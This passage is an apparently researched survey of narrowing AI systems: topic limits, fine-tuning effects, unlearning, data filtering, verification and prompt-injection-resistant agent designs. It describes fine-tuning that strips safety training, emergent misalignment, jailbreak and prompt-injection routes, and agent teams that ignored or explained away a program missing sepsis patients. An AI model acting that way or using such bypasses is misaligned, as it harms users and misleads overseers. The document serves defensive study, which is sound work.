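| Permitted text | Off-topic text | Internal features | Existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from online newsgroups | Film reviews | 0.92 | 0.998 |
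| One category of news | The other three categories | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| 150 kinds of user request | Requests of other kinds | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The new method separated categories of news well but did poorly on the last task, which is the closest to a company's needs. Catching 95% of the off-topic requests there would have meant also flagging 83% of the legitimate ones. A model with 9 billion parameters reduced that to 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson believe the features are too coarse to tell so many specific requests apart.

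Some of the apparent mistakes came from overlap between topics. When business news was the permitted topic, the technology articles that got through were mostly about technology companies' profits and acquisitions, which a reader could reasonably call business news. The tests used ordinary text, so they don't show how well the method would work against someone who disguised a request.

### What fine-tuning does to safety training

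Fine-tuning can make a model better at one job and more likely to refuse others, but it can also weaken the model's existing safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this weakening in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and in Meta's Llama-2-Chat. A later summary for policymakers, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), reported that training on ten harmful examples led both models to answer most harmful requests, including kinds that the examples had not covered. The training cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

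The models also answered more harmful requests after the researchers fine-tuned them on popular, innocent datasets, though the effect was smaller than with the deliberately harmful examples. A company that only wants a specialised assistant therefore has reason to worry too. Henderson and colleagues imagine someone who adapts a model for a school app without realising that this has removed some of its safeguards. They suggest that developers warn customers of the risk and repeat the safety training after fine-tuning, but they knew of no remedy that was sure to work. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

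In those experiments, fine-tuning mainly made models more willing to do what users asked. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect, now called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model.

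Betley and colleagues ran two controls, and neither produced the broader misbehaviour. One fine-tuned models on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational. So neither programming nor flawed code was enough by itself to cause the misbehaviour. The context mattered, perhaps because an assistant that gives a user unsafe code without a warning is treating that user badly, and the models learned to behave badly more generally. A company is unlikely to choose such training data on purpose, but the experiment shows that a developer who tests a fine-tuned model only on its intended job could miss a change in how it behaves elsewhere.

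A model built for one profession can still have uneven safeguards within that field. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) reports that a Google medical model almost never gave answers saying users could skip emergency care, but readily gave firm verdicts on whether drugs were safe to take together. We would need to compare it with the general model it was built on to know whether medical training caused the difference.

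An operator who fine-tunes a model to keep it on topic therefore needs to test both whether it stays on topic and whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Yunis and colleagues measured whether their models refused irrelevant requests, such as recipes and mathematics problems, but did not check whether the models' handling of dangerous ones had changed. As long as the topic limit holds, it blocks dangerous requests along with other off-topic ones. But if fine-tuning has weakened the safety training, anyone who gets past the limit reaches a general model with weaker safeguards than it had before.

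## Can knowledge and skills be taken out of a model?

If the general model behind an assistant had never learned chemistry, a user who talked the assistant out of its role still couldn't get chemistry from it. Developers can create such gaps before training by collecting data on only one subject or by filtering unwanted material out of a huge general dataset. They can also start from a finished general model. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that the chosen task doesn't seem to need. Unlearning adjusts the parameters until the model does badly on the unwanted subject. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the finished model's outputs on the chosen task.

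### Learning a narrow skill from narrow data

The hospital's engineers trained their X-ray classifier only on scans, which is the most direct way to make a narrow model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses an artificial puzzle to show how this approach can fail.

Each input in the puzzle is a row of 68 digits, all ones and zeros. The first four digits act as switches. Each switch has its own four digits among the other 64, and the network has to learn which ones. When a single switch is on, the right answer is whether its four digits contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, the right answer is whether their 16 digits together contain an odd or even number of ones.

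The 16-digit version is very hard to learn directly because finding only some of the digits doesn't improve accuracy. A network that had found 15 of the 16 would still be right only half the time, since the last digit can flip the answer. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically in fewer than 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

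The successful networks probably solved the simple tasks in their first layer and combined the four answers in their second, so they never had to find all 16 digits at once. Networks with only one hidden layer, which were less able to build one result on another, learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

A skill that builds on simpler skills may therefore require broad training, even if nobody wants the simpler skills for their own sake. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show such a strong effect. They point out that driving models do not need to train on general text. The problem is probably more serious for jobs that involve language. A model that summarises contracts has to follow references to money, dates, places and people, and it probably couldn't learn all that from contracts alone.

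### Cutting skills out of a trained network

If some skills need broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then remove the skills it doesn't need. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small computing units that make up a network.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two separate families of the puzzle. They tried to keep the composite skill from one family and remove the composite skill from the other. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the wanted skill changed, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. After a little more training on the wanted skill, the pruned network often recovered it. But it could often still perform the unwanted skill to some extent, because the same neurons had contributed to both. The amount of overlap varied between networks that differed only in their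 random starting values, so a developer could not assume a method that worked on one network would work on another.

The researchers then added a step before pruning. They continued training on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty for every neuron in use:

quantity to minimise = error on the wanted skill + λ × Σ √(sum of a neuron's squared weights)

A neuron's weights are the parameters that connect it to others, the sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds λ√(9 + 16) = 5λ. A neuron that helps only with the unwanted skill adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks its weights towards zero. The penalty also pushes the network towards doing the wanted task with a few neurons instead of many. After this step the researchers could prune more heavily, and could not recover the unwanted skill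 at any level of pruning.

They next compared pruning with training from scratch and with distillation on more realistic tasks. Pruned networks learned to recognise only the even digits in MNIST with less data and fewer neurons than networks trained by the other two methods. The researchers also pruned a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, trained it briefly on Python programs, and compared it with small models trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python code better. In the language model, pruning and retraining alone seemed more efficient than adding the penalty first.

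After some retraining, language models pruned at random did about as well as those that had lost the parts least important to Python, so the method had apparently not found separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons. Michaud and colleagues showed that pruning is an efficient way to make a smaller model that is good at Python. They did not test what else the pruned models could still do, so their results don't show that the models lost all their other abilities.

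It is unclear whether strong, narrow versions of today's models are possible. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to move a few of them into a smaller model. If its intelligence comes from one procedure that it applies to everything, there may be no separate part to move.

### Unlearning after training

Shared parts are also a problem for unlearning. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much the sharing matters. They trained six small language models on the English Wikipedia in a way that separated biology from other subjects inside the network to varying degrees. They then used three standard unlearning methods on each model to try to remove biology.

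Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the least separated model did for the same amount of forgotten biology. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may also have changed the models in ways other than separation.

Worse, unlearned knowledge can come back. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used an unlearning method to try to remove several subjects from a model, then trained it further on those subjects. The model then performed almost as well on them as one that had never unlearned anything. The researchers conclude that the method had trained the model to suppress the knowledge without removing it.

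Distillation may offer a way around this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers first made a teacher model unlearn a language or a type of arithmetic, then trained a student with random starting parameters to imitate it. The student learns only from the teacher's behaviour, so it need not inherit knowledge the teacher has but does not show. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), such a student can match a model trained only on harmless data. But the developer has to train a second model from scratch, which removes much of unlearning's cost advantage.

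### Leaving the material out

The most thorough public test of filtering concerns knowledge related to biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and, before training the others, removed documents related to biological threats.

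The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two keywords from a list. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version had a classifier review the suspicious documents in the final stage, and removed only about 5% of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did much worse on questions chosen as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and on one version of that test they scored no better than chance. The researchers built that version because a model could score 46% on the usual four-option test by always picking the longest answer.

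O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The researchers acknowledge that this amount is not large in absolute terms. They expect an attacker would have more trouble assembling good material, since the harmless collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

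Filtering also held up when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The filtered models still lacked the filtered knowledge, while models protected only by circuit breakers quickly regained the knowledge that had been suppressed. Filtering therefore avoids the accidental damage that a company's own fine-tuning can do to other safeguards.

A model can still use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Circuit breakers reduced this ability, so they complement filtering, but no combination of the defences withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the information in the prompt.

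An agent that can search the web may therefore find what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the material too, so the model might add little. They also suggest that a developer could use this weakness by keeping sensitive material in a separate database and giving the model access only when it is working for trusted users.

### How much companies filter

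Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33% of the model's advantage over guessing. Tests of prose, programming and general knowledge showed no significant loss. However, the unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how much the filter would remove from a more knowledgeable model.

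Measuring a filter's accuracy on sample documents is no substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it. One of Anthropic's classifiers was the most accurate at sorting sample documents written by a language model. But when the researchers used it to double-check another classifier's decisions on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful test than one trained without any filter.

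OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies can afford this kind of work but reveal very little about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much knowledge filtering has removed from any commercial model.

### More precise removal

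Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and can still miss short passages. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents, so they filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology.

The largest of these models had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. After whole documents were filtered instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but did only slightly worse in biology and no worse in subjects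 further from medicine.

Token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model can easily distinguish a subject it has learned from one it hasn't. That ability could also help an assistant recognise off-topic requests.

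Without refusal training, the filtered models still tried to answer. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another wrote that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. If the hospital removed medical knowledge from its appointments assistant, a patient who asked for advice might get a confident but worthless answer. The hospital would still need the assistant to refuse.

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in parameters that the developer can delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Wikipedia and set aside a small group of its parameters for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only those parameters could change. For certain other articles, the researchers switched the biology parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the biology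 parameters to zero.

Setting aside parameters for an unwanted subject helps when labels are wrong. If a filter misses a biology article, the article stays in the training data and the whole model learns from it. In Shilov and colleagues' models, unlabelled material on the unwanted subject still mostly changed the parameters set aside for that subject. For the same performance on other subjects, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, although it slowed general training by about 6%.

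They also measured how much biology text each model had to read to catch up with one that had never lost the subject:

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the parameters set aside for biology | 92 million tokens |

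The unlearned model recovered about seven times as fast as the one whose biology parameters the researchers had deleted. This result fits Roland and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject. In one experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of programming. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Filtering would take 16 runs to produce the same versions. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject.

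A company could then give a vetted virology laboratory the full model and everyone else a version without virology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any of its products, and that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks. Roland and colleagues add that removal improves with model size only when each model is compared with an unmodified one of the same size. Their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones.

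### Viruses and the Evo 2 model

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models that developers publish in full. Evo 2, a general model of DNA, learned from genomes across all domains of life. According to NVIDIA, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, from its training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

Later tests found that excluding such data from training weakens a model in the intended area, but the effect may not last once people can modify the model (e.g. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*; Princeton CITP, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*). Excluding data is therefore more useful alongside controls on who can download the model than as a replacement for them.

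### What can be removed

Factual knowledge of a distinct subject is the easiest to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because such facts are precise and come from a small share of the training documents. For example, a model is unlikely to work out the details of a rare laboratory technique from documents about cooking and history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower kinds of behaviour.

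Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests are harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. A model can be insulting without specialist knowledge, and it may need training on some harmful text to recognise it.

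Abilities that grow out of general skill are even harder to remove, and computer security is the clearest example. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its ability to find software flaws came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently. According to ITPro, Anthropic then experimented with reducing such abilities while training Claude Opus 4.7.

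In July 2026 Anthropic said it had also deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on these tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. Quartz (2026) reports that Opus 5 found flaws 79.4% of the time, close to the 80% for Mythos 5, a model with stronger security skills, but turned flaws into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

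Holding back the training may therefore have limited one part of the ability, but it did not prevent the other. Avoiding practice on security tasks is also a weaker measure than removing everything about security from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in this field. Programmers must find a flaw before they can repair it, and finding it is also much of an attacker's work.

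Sometimes the harmful ability and the wanted one are the same, as with writing phishing and marketing emails, so no method could remove one and leave the other. For the hospital's appointments assistant, the two overlap only partly. The assistant doesn't need to know drug doses, and a developer might be able to filter out most of that knowledge. But if patients describe their symptoms and expect it to book the right clinic, it needs some of the medical knowledge it would use to give them advice.

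## What can be guaranteed about a narrow system?

Testing can't show that a system has no weaknesses left. The repaired Go programs did well against the attackers they had trained on but then lost to new ones. A certificate is a mathematical bound that holds for every input, so it would avoid this problem for the behaviour it covers. Proving such a bound requires a precise statement of what the system should do and a system simple enough to analyse. A narrow system is more likely to meet both conditions, which is the strongest technical argument for specialisation.

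### Proving things about a small network

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It first used a two-gigabyte table of advice, which engineers then trained 45 neural networks to replace in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, for the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the simulated cases.

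*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that can rule this out. Each network has 300 internal units. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (on) or zero otherwise (off). If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear arithmetic, which computers handle easily. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

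The method works because most of these combinations never need checking. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and the question concerns only inputs with a between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. The total must lie between 0.6 and 0.9, so the unit is always on for those inputs. Katz and colleagues' program tried both on and off only for units it couldn't settle in other ways. Often, it had to do this for only about a tenth of the units before it could settle the rest.

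They tested ten rules. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise carrying on in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. After 11 hours of checking another rule, the program found an input on which one network gave the wrong advice. Simulations had already shown signs of this error, and the researchers said that retraining would address it. Five checks ran out of time, four of them on the same rule.

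A different rule was that carrying on should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed in 35 networks because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The program had correctly found that the networks broke the rule, but the rule didn't quite capture what the engineers wanted.

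Verification has become much faster since 2017, when one of the proofs took about 50 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The table shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, did on the ACAS Xu networks and some of the others.

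| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved safe | Found a counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

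VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But size predicts difficulty poorly. The vision transformers are tiny, yet the winning program left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain more complicated operations than the other networks in the table. The people who set these questions had also removed the easy ones. Another program reported proofs for all 200 questions, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this set of questions is badly suited to exposing false proofs.

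The questions also differ in how much they cover. An ACAS Xu rule applies to a range of encounters, because five numbers describe an encounter completely. Each VGG-16 proof covers one photograph and limited changes to it. The hospital's engineers have no exact specification of pneumonia, so they couldn't prove that their X-ray classifier is always right. They could prove that no change up to a certain size would alter its reading of a particular scan, but they would need a separate proof for each scan.

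Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but the network may become less accurate. One set of networks in the competition classifies small colour photographs. A network trained to withstand changes of 2 steps per pixel, on the usual scale of 255, labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and the researchers could certify 66.0%. For changes of 8 steps, the figures for the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. A hospital would have to decide how many mistakes on ordinary images it would accept in exchange for protection against deliberately altered ones.

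For a chatbot, even stating the problem is hard. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why nobody can check a language model on every prompt up to a given length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box might have to try them all.

The text filters in the table avoid this difficulty by being small. One detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions. A larger language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a region around the numbers for that sentence and some of its rewordings. The proof does not cover the larger model or rewordings that fall outside the region. Still, a developer might be able to use a small model to limit what a large one does, even without understanding the large one.

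### Keeping a language model on its subject

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a small model in this way. Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model, L, with a much smaller model, G, that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. It handles a prompt x as follows:

1. L writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L would write exactly this answer to this prompt. It also calculates G(y), the probability that G would write the same answer without having seen the prompt.
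3. The system releases the answer if L(y|x)/G(y) is at most 2^(kN), where k is a number the operator chooses.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows from the third step. Consider any particular answer y. If it fails the check, the system never releases it. If it passes, L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance that L writes it on a given attempt is no higher than that. With up to T attempts, the chance is at most T times as high:

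probability of releasing y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for anything an attacker types, including jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. The system prompts in *OffTopicEval* have no such bound, although some of them worked well.

Suppose someone wants the hospital's appointments assistant to write a particular ten-token sentence about tax evasion. G was trained only on text about appointments and gives each token a probability of 0.01, so G(y) is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. With k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

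With k = 2, L's probability can be at most four times G's per token, on average. A successful jailbreak might make L give each token in the sentence a probability of 0.5, which is 50 times G's, and the system would reject the answer. The sentence passes only if L's average is at most 0.04, which gives the whole ten-token sentence a probability of at most 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. So an attacker can only get the sentence past the check with a prompt that makes L extremely unlikely to write it.

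By contrast, suppose G gives each of the ten tokens in an ordinary sentence about appointments a probability of 0.3. The bound is then 2²⁰ × 0.3¹⁰, or about 6. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the certificate doesn't restrict this answer. The answer might still fail the check if L gave it a much higher probability than G did, which is how the method ends up refusing good answers.

Emde and colleagues tried VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical experiment, L had 8 billion parameters and G had 184 million. When they set k so that the system refused 10% of good answers, at least 95% of the off-topic samples in each experiment had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. G only had to recognise text on the subject, and it was much worse than L at the task, so a developer couldn't use G alone.

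They also measured how much certification lowered L's score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted toward the score only if L chose the right answer and a correct full answer passed the check. The score was 73.4% without a certificate. It fell to 66.7% when the bound for every off-topic answer in the test set had to be at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

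The bound an operator needs depends on how busy the service is. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second, whose operator can tolerate one off-topic answer a year. They say this requires a bound of about 10⁻⁹. With a bound of 10⁻⁵, the same service could give a particular bad answer about once every three hours if every request were the best possible attack. A small clinic might manage with a weaker guarantee than a busy public service, which would have to give up many good answers to get a strong one.

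The bound also applies to only one exact answer at a time, and a bad answer can be worded in countless ways. With the same k and T as before, the bounds for all bad ten-token answers add up to 2²⁰ times G's probability of writing any of them. To keep this total below 1%, G would have to write a bad ten-token answer less than once in 100 million attempts. For answers of 100 tokens, the multiplier is 2²⁰⁰. Emde and colleagues consider the total intractable in practice, since nobody can list all the bad answers or define them precisely. They instead report the weakest bound in a test set, and a bad answer outside that set could have a weaker one.

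The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful answers within the subject. "Keep taking your tablets before the appointment" and "Stop taking your tablets before the appointment" contain nearly the same words, and a small model may assign them equal probability. Because G doesn't take the prompt as input, it can also approve an answer that would only suit a different question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower.

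The certificate also would not stop an assistant from cancelling the wrong appointment, since a cancellation is on topic, so an agent that takes actions needs a different kind of guarantee.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be made secure, because the usual defences depend on a model or a person who can be fooled. Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them. A filter that looks for attacks is often another model, so an attack that deceives both models still succeeds. Asking people to approve each action works only while they pay attention, and tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

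They therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and design the software around it to limit the damage. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns for doing this.

| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A misleading request can trigger the wrong action from the list |
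| Plan then execute | The model commits to a series of actions before it reads any outside data | Planted text can change what goes into those actions, and the user's own message can contain an attack |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and stores its results where the first can use but not read them | The stored results can be false, or contain instructions for whoever reads them next |
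| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program handles the outside data | Planted text can still change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query, so the message can't affect the reply | The message can still distort the query |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. An attacker who has put instructions in a calendar entry can't add a third step or a second recipient, but can still change what the email says. That could be serious if the new text asks the boss to approve a payment.

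Map-reduce gives an attacker fewer options. If an agent collects this month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A prompt injection in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, but it can't make the agent send anything else. The attacker could get the same result without prompt injection by submitting a fake invoice.

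Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for the furniture shop's customer-service chatbot. The simplest is a topic filter, but a mixed request can get past it, as with their booking assistant. A stricter design compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the one it matches. An attacker may be able to disguise a message so that it matches the wrong request, but gains little if everything on the list is harmless. However, the chatbot also refuses honest customers' reasonable requests if its designers didn't think of them.

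Context minimisation, the remaining design, suits a shop that wants the model to write its own replies. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including the discount instructions, and the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

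Giving a system only the access it needs, known as least privilege, limits the damage further, often with little loss of usefulness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would give the booking assistant only the permissions of the user it is working for, and they expect this not to make it less useful. They would also stop it from reading event descriptions, where someone else could plant an attack, because it only needs to know which times are free. The hospital could likewise give its appointments assistant only the permissions of the patient it is working for. A planted instruction might still make the assistant cancel that patient's appointment, but not anyone else's.

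These guarantees come from ordinary software, which programmers can inspect and sometimes prove correct, so they don't depend on the model behaving well. But the programmers have to know in advance which actions a job requires and what form the data will take. That is easy for booking appointments but much harder for writing software. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer for a programming agent, the agent receives only a strictly formatted summary of outside code, without explanations or examples. Many programmers would find such an agent much less useful.

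In their ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge security and usefulness by argument and don't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under each design. They warn that no single pattern is likely to be enough, and recommend combining several in agents built for a particular application.

### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Many of these designs divide a task among several models or programs, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend for software in general. A guarantee for each part doesn't automatically extend to the whole system. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice the ACAS Xu networks give, but they didn't prove that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, which also depends on how the aircraft moves and what the other pilot does.

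Researchers can sometimes include a system's surroundings in the proof. One set of questions in Ladner and colleagues' competition concerns whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and two programs settled all 80. To make this possible, the researchers replaced the physics of flight with a small neural network that approximates it, so the proofs depend on how accurate that approximation is.

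Nobody has a comparable model of how several language-model agents will behave together, so researchers have to run experiments. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. In each team, a project manager split a programming job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the tests with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

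One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The researchers had made sure that no program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to miss. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, that would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

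Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

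No attacker was involved, and no agent was trying to do harm. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it was missing patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away, or treat it as another agent's job.

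A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points. The link was weaker for the news recommender, so diffusion of responsibility probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

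This finding complicates the case for specialisation. The coders ran on general models, but each had a narrow job and mostly kept to it, which is what an operator normally wants. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent can also be dangerous when it goes beyond its assignment, but in these teams no coder's assignment included the safety of the finished program.

Several obvious remedies, such as a group chat or having agents review one another's work, didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one of the coders responsible for meeting them. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the news task, it worked for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

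The experiments cover only one company's models, and both programming jobs forced a choice between safety and another goal. Teams might do better when the two don't conflict. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as the standard, but a hospital might prefer a different balance between missed cases and cost.

An adversary can also combine two individually safe models to do a harmful task that neither can reliably do alone, as Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in a 2025 study cited by Srinivasan and colleagues. Each developer could test its own model thoroughly and miss this, because the harm appears only when someone else uses the models together.

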